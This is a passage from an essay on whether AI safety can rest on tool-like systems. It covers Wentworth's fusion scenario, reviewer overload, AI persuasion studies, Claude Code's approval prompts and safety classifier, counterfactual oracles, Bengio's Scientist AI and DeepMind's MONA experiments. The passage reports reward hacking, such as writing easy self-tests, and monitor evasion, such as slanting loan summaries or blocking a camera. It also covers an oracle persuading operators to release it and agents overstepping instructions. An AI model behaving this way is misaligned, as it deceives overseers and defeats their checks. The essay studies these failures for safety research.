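John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020) imagines a disaster in which nobody lies. A man asks GPT-N, a future language model, to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works as described. He shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. He never thought to ask GPT-N whether anyone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. If he had, he would have learned that they could. Eventually, people will build thermonuclear weapons at home.

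The disaster happens even though the man means well and GPT-N never acts, the two conditions that reassured Karnofsky. The man can't take the plans back, either. Wentworth points out that sharing information is irreversible, and that an AI that couldn't share any would be of little use.

One commenter thought this was really a story about dangerous technology reaching everyone, and suggested keeping such models under tight control. That would keep the design from thieves, but a small group of trusted users could still publish it with good intentions.

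Wentworth argues that people want powerful AI for problems too complicated for them, and that these are the problems whose dangers they are least likely to notice. He concludes that a system is not safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions. He compares tool AI to a table saw, which is safe if and only if its operator uses it safely. Some saws are designed to stop automatically when the blade touches skin, so they protect users who forget the danger.

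Rohin Shah replied that people who favour tool AI claim that a tool wouldn't be working against its users, and don't usually claim that nothing bad can happen with it. He also thought Wentworth's conclusion was too strong, because accident rates have probably fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen. Wentworth had said that leaving safety to users means rolling the dice at every use. Shah hoped that people would roll them less and less often, so that the total number of rolls stayed limited.

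In an invented example, a constant 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century. If the chance starts at 1% but shrinks by a tenth every year, the total stays below 10% over any length of time. Which case is more realistic depends on whether people can learn from small accidents before they have a large one. They have had many small accidents with table saws to learn from, but a bomb might be the first sign of trouble with the generator.

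Even experts with every reason to be careful can overlook something basic. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused a disputed number of deaths and seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The designers had certainly considered how large the blast would be, but they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to it.

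One remedy is to have the AI list the questions its user should ask. This would have worked in Wentworth's story, because GPT-N had the information about the bomb and would have answered honestly. It works less well when the user can't judge the answers, and the list may have no natural end. In the forum discussion *what are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, someone includes radiation levels in the goal for a fusion reactor, and a critic then asks about toxic chemicals, waste heat, electromagnets that could disrupt electronics, escaping nanobots, and a second AI that fills the universe with fusion reactors.

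A model trained to imitate published writing might not give the warning unprompted. One of Wentworth's commenters imagined that 99% of the people who invented such a generator would notice the danger and keep quiet. The only articles would come from the 1% who hadn't noticed, and a model imitating those articles would leave out the danger too.

Omissions are hard to see even in much simpler documents. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a literature review that an AI model wrote from papers people had selected. The review seemed competent at first, but it had left out eleven of the assigned papers. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such omissions happen. People could check the review against the list of assigned papers, but nobody has a complete list of the effects a flood plan should mention.

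There is a rough way to estimate how much reviewers are missing. Biologists use it to count fish. Suppose that two people inspect a plan separately, that each finds 10 faults, and that only 1 fault is on both lists. The second person has found a tenth of the first person's faults, and so perhaps a tenth of all the faults there are:

$$\text{total faults} \approx \frac{10 \times 10}{1} = 100$$

The two reviewers have found 19 faults between them, which leaves about 81. This estimate assumes that they work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and the points raised by two human reviewers overlapped by only 3.4%. This suggests that when one expert doesn't mention a problem, that is weak evidence that the problem isn't there. It doesn't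 mean that the papers were full of undiscovered errors, because reviewers differ in taste as well as in what they notice.

Another of Wentworth's commenters proposed that an AI should hand over a design only once it has good reason to believe that the user understands the design's consequences. The commenter also noted that an agent that had learned its user's values could infer that he wouldn't want home fusion if it endangered the world. In this case an agent might be safer than a tool. But the commenter warned that such an agent might learn the values wrongly, become too confident to accept correction, or manipulate the user.

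### When the AI argues for its plan

A reviewer may have to judge a plan while the AI that wrote it explains why it is good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI can be, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

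The AI systems moved people by about 13 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. The researchers gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. With the tool, the debaters reached 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

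The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It had been sending about 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters sent 54 words after a minute and a half. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

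These participants were in a very different position from an engineer who has a month to read a flood plan. They were paid volunteers in online surveys with nothing at stake, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. An engineer can consult colleagues and look things up. The AI was also instructed to persuade, which a tool that scores plans as Karnofsky proposed would not be. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how often an AI could persuade an expert to approve a bad dam. But experts still have reason to distrust the feeling of having learned a lot, since false claims produced that feeling as strongly as true ones. Knowing more about the issue helped only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more.

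In a fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, so the effect extends to actions, at least ones that involve small sums. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That decline would help a town only if it had not yet built its dam.

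### When there is too much to read

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that academic reviewers long treated clear, thorough prose as a sign of clear thought and thorough method. This did little harm when writing well took effort. Now a single author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle, so Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. A reviewer of strategic plans could ignore the style but not the argument, which is often most of what there is to review.

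Software companies have already had more AI output than their staff can read. In June 2025 a company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews, grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to deal with.

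| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers may have read the code they approved without comment, but it is hard to believe that they doubled their careful reading and found nothing more to comment on.

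The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that this measure misses many defects, incidents and long-term maintenance problems. The AI reviews may have caught what people no longer looked for, or some of the damage may take longer to appear. A software company can usually undo a bad change, so it can review changes less strictly than a town choosing a dam. The study is better evidence about how reviewers behave when their workload grows than about how many dangerous plans they would approve.

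Coding agents provide evidence about much smaller decisions. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked its user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97% by August 2026.

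Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate isn't a fault in itself. To find out what users miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

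Anthropic published these figures in support of a product change that removed most of the requests, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. The result also doesn't transfer directly to strategic plans. People would give a flood plan far more attention than the fifty-first approval request in a session, so 13.6% is probably too pessimistic in that respect. But the testers faced a plainly dangerous command, and a bad flood plan might look sensible. The decline within a session is more informative, because it suggests that asking people to approve every small step can weaken their review.

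Experienced users of Claude Code seem to approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to an Anthropic study of millions of interactions described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. These users could watch the agent work and stop it when something looked odd, but someone who receives a finished plan from a tool has nothing to interrupt until people start carrying it out.

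### Checking with the help of another AI

Shah had asked why other AI systems couldn't help people judge. Older research on this is mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan (2024), combinations often fell short on decisions but showed promise on creative tasks. They also tended to do better where people could outperform the AI by themselves, but someone checking a plan they couldn't have made is not in that position.

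A person who overrules a good AI at the wrong times can get worse results than the AI would alone. Suppose an AI answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If its user corrects 20 of its errors but also overrules 50 correct answers, together they get 870 right. But average accuracy is the wrong measure for a reviewer whose job is to prevent disasters, because correcting one error that would have flooded a town can outweigh the 50 mistaken overrulings.

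Those experiments predate current AI systems. In Anthropic's more recent test, a second AI model, called a classifier, judged the same dangerous commands as the testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so the two together would have caught 943. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers should have stopped about 16. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

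The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and found that the classifier did worse on a test set when it also received the agent's messages and command results. Withholding explanations looks like a sensible precaution for human reviewers too, when they can understand a plan without them.

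The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. The classifier's rules also describe dangers that engineers already know about, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company, so Wentworth's generator would have broken one only if somebody had already thought of the bomb.

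Reviewing a scientific paper resembles reviewing a strategic plan, since both can be long, technical and open to dispute. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 81.8% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct. A tool that finds real problems is useful even if it misses many, because people can often confirm a problem once the tool points it out. But the AI reviewers agreed with one another far more than people did, making the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time. A panel of three AI reviewers found only about half of a human panel's specific criticisms. Adding more similar models may therefore do little to catch the problems they all miss.

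Scientists who have received AI reviews have a similar impression. The organisers of AAAI, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews for its 2026 meeting and then surveyed authors and members of the reviewing committee. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 49.4% thought they had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. These are opinions, so they can't show whether the final decisions improved. Both studies also concern finished work, whereas a reviewer of a plan has to judge what will happen if people follow it.

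### Refusing, simplifying and testing

The engineer can refuse any plan she doesn't understand, test it on a small scale first, or ask for a simpler one, even if, on a pessimistic reading of this evidence, reviewers approve most of what they see, tire quickly and can't tell when someone is misleading them. Some evidence suggests that people do push back when the question is large enough. The Claude Code users who refused only 3% of permission requests rejected 39% of the plans that the agent put to them. Anthropic doesn't say why, and many of those plans may have been harmless but not what the user wanted. People are therefore willing to refuse plans, but we can't tell from this figure whether they refuse the right ones.

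Refusing every plan that nobody understands would mean losing some good ones. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Whether to refuse depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a good plan would bring the town 1 unit of benefit and a harmful one would do 1,000 units of harm. The engineer should then approve a plan she can't check only if she puts the chance of harm below about 1 in 1,000. She could accept a much higher chance of harm for a new kind of park bench.

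Simpler plans are easier to check but may achieve less. A higher flood wall, for example, might protect the town from fewer floods than a cleverer scheme. The alternative is to divide a complicated plan into parts that people can understand. In the discussion of fusion reactors, the reply to the critic who listed many side effects was to give the AI one subtask at a time, such as assembling a power subsystem from a given set of parts, and have people check each one.

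But parts that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. A plan with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts, and checking each pair for an hour would take one person about two and a half working years. In reply to another commenter, Wentworth gave the example of an aircraft with many switches. One combination of settings always extends the flaps, but it also retracts the landing gear if another switch is in the wrong position between four and five on a Thursday. Checking each switch by itself wouldn't reveal this, and checking each component of the fusion generator might not reveal that the whole generator could become a bomb.

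Testing can reveal problems that nobody predicted, which makes it the best of the three answers to Wentworth's scenario. But it takes a lot of tests to rule out a rare disaster. If each trial independently has a chance $p$ of failing, the number of trials without a failure that would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This comes to about 300 trials for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and about 3,000 for the 1 in 1,000 that the engineer needs, but she has only one river. If she doesn't understand a plan, trials are her only evidence that it works. If she understands why a flood wall holds, she can get by with far fewer trials, because she can also rely on what engineers have learned from other walls.

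Time and scale also limit what she can learn. If the harm takes ten years to appear, each stage of testing has to last at least that long. A trial on a small stream may not show what the plan would do to a large river, and a full-scale trial can do the damage it was meant to prevent, as Castle Bravo did. The fusion generator would have passed its trial in the first garage, because the danger came from what other people could do with the plans.

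## Designs that answer questions without pursuing outcomes

A plan is easier to check if the system that produced it had no incentive to mislead the reader. Karnofsky's program has no such incentive, because it scores each action by what would happen if someone carried it out. But developers build today's most capable systems by training neural networks, adjusting them until their outputs earn good scores, rather than by writing down a scoring rule and a search. A network trained this way may learn to choose answers for the effects those answers have. Several researchers have tried to design the training so that an answer's effects never improve its score.

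### Forecasts that make themselves true

Rewarding a system only for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of how many of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings this week. In an ordinary week, 3% or 7% do, with equal probability. The bank keeps enough cash to pay 30%. If the forecast is higher than 30%, customers hurry to withdraw before the cash is gone, and 90% of them do.

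| Published forecast | Customers who then withdraw |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% or 7% |
| 20% | 3% or 7% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% |

Two of these forecasts still hold after customers have read them. A forecast of 5% is right on average but always off by two percentage points, while a forecast of 90% is exactly right. If the developers penalise the system by the square of its error, the weekly penalty is 4 for forecasting 5% and zero for forecasting 90%. Training that tries both and reinforces the better one will settle on 90%, and the bank will fail. The system can cause a run without anyone asking for one, and without any hostility to banks, because a run is easier to predict than an ordinary week.

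Useful warnings have the opposite problem. If an AI forecasts that the river will flood 40 houses, and the town keeps them all dry with sandbags, the forecast was valuable but scores badly. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly says that people who ask about risks want predictions that fail because someone acted on them, whereas an oracle rewarded for giving the answer most likely to come true may phrase that answer in a way that makes it come true.

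### The counterfactual oracle

One remedy is to score the system only on answers that nobody reads. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls a system trained this way a counterfactual oracle. The paper's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and cares only about its reward, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, which would earn it more reward than anything else could. An ordinary oracle would always give that answer. Switching it off before anyone reads its answers would remove its incentive to give that answer, but also any incentive to answer well.

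Their design works like this:

1. The operators ask for the value of some quantity $F$, such as the share of customers who will withdraw, and the oracle gives an answer, $o$.
2. Usually the operators switch the oracle off at once with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
3. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" happens. Nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits to find out the true value of $F$, then rewards the oracle for accuracy.

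Let $E$ stand for an erasure, and let $I_E$ be 1 when one happens and 0 when it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score to an honest estimate of the average. The squared error with a minus sign, $-(F-o)^2$, is one such rule. With it, the oracle's expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = -P(E)\left[\text{Var}(F \mid E) + \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\big)^2\right] + \big(1-P(E)\big)\times 0$$

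The variance and the average in the square brackets describe what happens when nobody has read the answer, so the oracle's answer can't change either of them. The oracle does best by setting $o$ equal to the average.

For the bank, that average is 5%. If erasures happen 1% of the time, answering 5% has an expected reward of $-0.01 \times 4 = -0.04$. Answering 90% has an expected reward of $-0.01 \times (4 + 85^2) = -72.29$, because the answer is scored only in weeks when it is erased, and in those weeks no customer reads the forecast, so there is no run. A message written to persuade the operators to release the oracle also gains the oracle nothing, because it can work only if someone reads it, and the reward is zero whenever someone does.

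The argument fails if the oracle can tamper with the automatic scorer or the random draw. It also fails if the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. If it expected the second to announce 90%, 90% would be accurate again.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small version with a neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 when no forecast was published. When one was published, a company made 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the forecast profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network forecast 6. The network learned only from erasures, the cases where its forecast was not published. It became almost perfectly accurate in those cases, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. If people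 ask about every company equally often, the average squared error of the published forecasts is about 19.

A network scored on published forecasts would have learned to make forecasts that come true once published. For the company that would have made 6 without a published forecast, that forecast is 10.5, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. Publishing it would have raised the company's profit by 4.5. This network would have predicted outcomes after publication more accurately than the counterfactual oracle, which gives up that accuracy so that it has no incentive to influence the outcome.

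It also cannot be used for many questions, because the automatic scorer must be able to check the answer after an erasure. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. The town's engineer could ask how high the river will rise next week, but if she asked how well a new wall would work, the town would have to build the wall after every erased answer and wait to see. Even weekly forecasts give the system little to learn from. With a 1% chance of erasure, a thousand weeks of questions, or about 19 years, would yield roughly ten scored answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. Operators should then not have to withhold real answers, but the result depends on the model.

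When people can't settle a question without reading the oracle's answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest limiting what the oracle can say. A low-bandwidth oracle picks from a short list of answers that its operators believe are all harmless. For example, to find the most promising of several research projects, the operators could fund the oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its pick turns out. Because people read these answers, a stock tip from such an oracle can still be self-fulfilling. Splitting a long answer between two oracles is also risky, because each might supply half of a dangerous message if nobody can check the halves separately.

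Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle pursues a goal. Both designs try to make honest answers the best way to achieve that goal, rather than prevent the oracle from having one. This depends on the oracle caring about exactly the reward its designers chose, for one question at a time. If training instead produced a system that wanted more copies of itself running next year, it could use the unscored answers to pursue that goal, because those are the ones people read.

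A simple loop could also turn a counterfactual oracle into part of an agent. A trading program might request price forecasts every morning and buy whatever looks cheap. The oracle would still get no reward for moving the market, although the program's owner might profit from doing so. The programmer would have to make sure the software doesn't automatically repeat a request when it gets no reply, because it would then ask again after every erasure, which the design forbids.

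### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that is meant to be intelligent without having goals and can only report probabilities. The paper argues that people could lose control of an AI only if it has three things: intelligence, a range of possible actions, and goal-directedness, which it defines as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A program that reports the chance of rain as accurately as it can has no such preference, but it would have a slight one if its developers counted missed storms twice as heavily as false alarms.

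It has two parts. A world model proposes theories, $T$, that might explain a body of data, $D$, and weighs them by how well they fit and how short they are:

$$P(T \mid D) \;\propto\; 2^{-\text{length of } T \text{ in bits}} \times P(D \mid T)$$

A theory that takes ten more bits to write down starts with about a thousandth of the weight, and has to fit the data about a thousand times better to catch up. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories instead of trusting the favourite:

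$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, T)$$

Suppose the town's engineer asks whether opening the floodgates tonight will drown anyone. One theory, with 90% of the weight, is that the channel downstream is clear, which would put the chance at 0.1%. Another, with 10%, is that a landslide has blocked it, which would put the chance at 30%. The average is

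$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 30\% \approx 3.1\%$$

A system that trusted its favourite theory would have reported a risk about thirty times smaller.

Averages like this make the system usable as a guardrail. Another AI, perhaps an agent, proposes an action, and the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause some specified harm. If the estimate is above a limit set by people, the guardrail blocks the action. With a limit of 1%, the guardrail would keep the floodgates shut. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the other AI might find its blind spots.

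Training on human writing is another danger, because a system that learns to imitate people may also imitate their ambitions and deceptions. The Scientist AI would instead treat text as something to explain. If a thousand web pages praise a builder's flood walls, the system would consider why people wrote them. The walls may be good, or the builder may have paid for the praise. The system would give each explanation a probability and could report the chance that the walls are good, rather than predict what the next web page will claim.

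The training objective has a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. Bengio and colleagues count this as a safety advantage, since a system with one correct answer to every question cannot choose a different answer for the effects it would have. In practice, the neural network only approximates the solution and can miss a good theory. They compare the search to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. To reduce the risk, they would supply every theory that human scientists have already proposed and set stricter limits where the estimates are uncertain. But if the world model never generates the landslide hypothesis, the guardrail will still put the probability of harm at 0.1% and open the gates.

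To address self-fulfilling forecasts, the 2025 proposal borrows the idea behind the counterfactual oracle. The system would predict what happens in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or affects nothing.

Bengio and colleagues concede Tallinn's old objection that a simple loop could turn such a system into an agent, possibly one that designs weapons. As a defence, they propose having another copy of the Scientist AI screen the questions and answers, but they say technical measures won't be enough without security and law.

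### LawZero's safety case

Bengio has since set up LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build the system. It opened in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. That July, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out the argument behind that confidence, a mathematical safety case for the part of the system that makes predictions. The paper's press release, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the predictor "disinterested" because it has no stake in what its predictions bring about.

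The main requirement is that training must ignore consequences. Developers must train the predictor on a fixed set of data and can't judge it by anything that happens after its release. They can't train two versions and keep the one that proves more accurate in use, because in the bank example that would favour the version that causes runs. They can add observations made after release to the training data for a later version, as long as they don't use them to select the current one.

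Before training, another program has to rewrite the raw data as statements that are true or false. For example, "Hello!" becomes "Bengio said 'Hello!'", which can be true or false. Most text becomes a record of who claimed what, and only things like direct measurements and proofs count as established facts. The predictor must also estimate whether each recorded claim is true. The paper lists the requirements for the rewriting program but doesn't supply a finished algorithm.

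Ordinary software around the predictor decides which answers to release. It compares the chance of harm if the answer goes out, $p_1$, with the chance if it doesn't, $p_0$, and withholds the answer if

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

The left side is about 1.65 for an answer that would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 5%, and about 0.41 for one that would raise it from 1% to 1.5%. With $\alpha$ set at 1, the system gives only the second answer.

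In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues have the predictor calculate what would follow from publishing each possible forecast, instead of assuming that nobody reads it. For the bank, forecasts of 5% and 90% would both come true. The surrounding software then chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. If no forecast would come true once published, the software can pick one that comes close. The system therefore still chooses an output for its consequences, but people can read the rule, and the rule has to rank only a few accurate forecasts, which is a far smaller job than ranking every plan for curing malaria.

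The safety case then asks how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues are concerned with disasters that would require the guardrail to underestimate harm many times over, or by a great deal. They sort all possible predictors into bands by how far each is from the ideal one. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the most that training multiplies that share. Then

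$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \leq C \times R$$

This might be tiny. Suppose a disaster requires the guardrail to fail on 40 separate questions, and each failure has an independent 50% chance. Then $R$ is $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. If training makes dangerous predictors a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one is still about one in a billion. Training that rewarded results could make $C$ enormous by selecting the rare predictors whose errors help produce those results, but training that ignores consequences does not directly select for them.

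This resembles Wentworth's argument about counting plans, except that here the dangerous items are rare instead of common, and it is open to the same question about how the draw works. My invented coin tosses are independent, if an example may be allowed an owner, but 

real errors often share a cause. A predictor with one false belief, for example that a certain gas is harmless, would underestimate the danger on all 40 questions at once. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for thinking that $C$ and $R$ are both small, but the theorem doesn't establish this, and nobody has measured either number for a real system.

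The safety case also measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign, given the data. If the data contains no hint that Wentworth's fusion generator can become a bomb, a predictor that approves the design counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude this problem from their guarantee, along with deliberate misuse and any agent built on top of the predictor.

They take more seriously the possibility that training produces an optimiser inside the network with its own aims. Such an optimiser would have to either describe its scheme in the system's explanations of its answers, where people could read it, or make a long series of coordinated errors, which the bound covers. They admit that the network may hold beliefs it can't put into words, which the explanations wouldn't reveal.

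It's hard to estimate how much performance this design gives up. The predictor withholds some answers, and it can't learn from success in the world, which is how developers now train many of their most useful systems. Its promised accuracy holds only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. A town deciding whether to open its floodgates would gain little from the safety argument if the predictor's answers were too vague to guide the decision.

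### Training on approval instead of results

Much useful work takes many steps, and a system doing it can use early steps to set up a later reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses this problem. The paper is from Google DeepMind, and its senior author, Rohin Shah, debated Yudkowsky in 2021.

In one experiment, a language model receives a programming problem and writes ten tests that a correct solution should pass. It then writes the solution, and part of its reward depends on how many of its own tests the solution passes. The model can earn that part of the reward by writing tests that are correct but so easy that almost any program will pass them. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its developers wouldn't want.

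Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the trick because it trains each step to increase the total of the present reward and all later ones. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight, each step aims to maximise

$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

MONA trains each step on its own immediate reward, $r_i^I$, plus an overseer's approval, $r_i^A$:

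$$r_i^I + r_i^A$$

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later. The system can therefore learn to act with foresight, but that foresight comes from the overseer's judgement rather than from which steps later turned out to be useful.

Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for being correct, and the program then earns 1.0 on the easy tests but 0.5 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training rewards the total, which is 1.9 for easy tests and 1.4 for thorough ones, so it pushes the model towards easy tests. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn 0.9, so training favours neither. An overseer who saw the value of thorough tests could make training favour them by adding some approval to their reward.

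Farquhar and colleagues also prove a more general version of this result. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the current situation, reward and approval. A MONA system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

### What the MONA experiments found

The programming experiment trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, ten times by each method. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write easy tests and got the higher reward on its own tests, but its programs did worse than those of the MONA-trained model on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, and the overseer's scores ignored how thorough the tests were, so MONA prevented the trick without anyone having to notice it.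 The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected what it learned.

In another experiment, a model summarised invented loan applications and then decided each one from its own summary. It was supposed to ignore one personal characteristic of the applicants, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it. The researchers set up the data so that this characteristic predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to slant its summaries in ways that revealed the characteristic without naming it, and the monitor rarely penalised them. When the researchers changed only the characteristic, the model's decisions changed too. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as was possible without using the characteristic,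 and its decisions stayed the same when the characteristic was changed.

The researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning the characteristic, and they got much the same results. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention it. Even so, the monitor seems to have contributed little, and most of the difference came from whether the summary earned credit for the later decision.

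The last experiment used a simple grid game with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1 point, each step costs 0.01, and the game ends when the camera sees a box go in. A program that looks far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then scores twice. The program trained with MONA pushed one box into the hole, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less reliable, the program had to look further ahead to do well, but when it looked too far ahead it blocked the camera again. A developer with a poor overseer will therefore be tempted to make the program look further ahead, and may get the behaviour that MONA was meant to prevent.

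These three demonstrations are small. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three to reward cheating.

### What the overseer has to supply

The protection disappears if the approval depends on results. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model finish each task and used the copy's score as the approval for the summary. The model in training quickly learned to slant its summaries to give the frozen copy hints. Farquhar and colleagues compare several sources of approval, listed here from safest to least safe.

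| Where the approval comes from | What it gives up or risks |
|---|---|
| The overseer asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't complete |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the system carries on | The system may mislead the overseer about that step |
| A research team or a prediction market makes the forecast | Forecasters may spot a trick and reward it because it works |
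| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation, and the result counts | The system may nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| The system finishes the task in a simulation, and the result counts | Nearly the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Overseers who approve steps during training don't face as many requests as the users who clicked through Claude Code's approval requests. The overseers can spend weeks reviewing a sample of steps because nothing is waiting on their answer, but they still have to understand what they approve.

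MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. A complete flood plan delivered all at once is also a single step, so training a tool on the engineer's approval of whole plans would reward any plan that fooled her, with or without MONA. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Their advice suits a tool consulted every week better than one that delivers a fifty-year plan.

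A system trained with MONA could still pursue a long-term goal. MONA only stops reinforcement learning from rewarding multi-step tricks, and the system may have picked up goals from human text or from training meant to give it a certain character. Ngo warned in 2020 that a system trained myopically might still learn to optimise as it works. Putting a MONA system in a loop would also change little, because MONA is a method for training agents, which already act, observe and act again. MONA does give the designer of a tool a way to reward advice without rewarding the results of that advice.

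The drawback is that the system won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't recognise as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have withheld approval, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Such systems can still surpass their overseers to some extent, because people can often recognise a good step that they wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. They developed it for systems whose tricks people can no longer detect, and for cases where even a rare hidden failure would be unacceptable.

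## Which hard tasks can be done without open-ended planning

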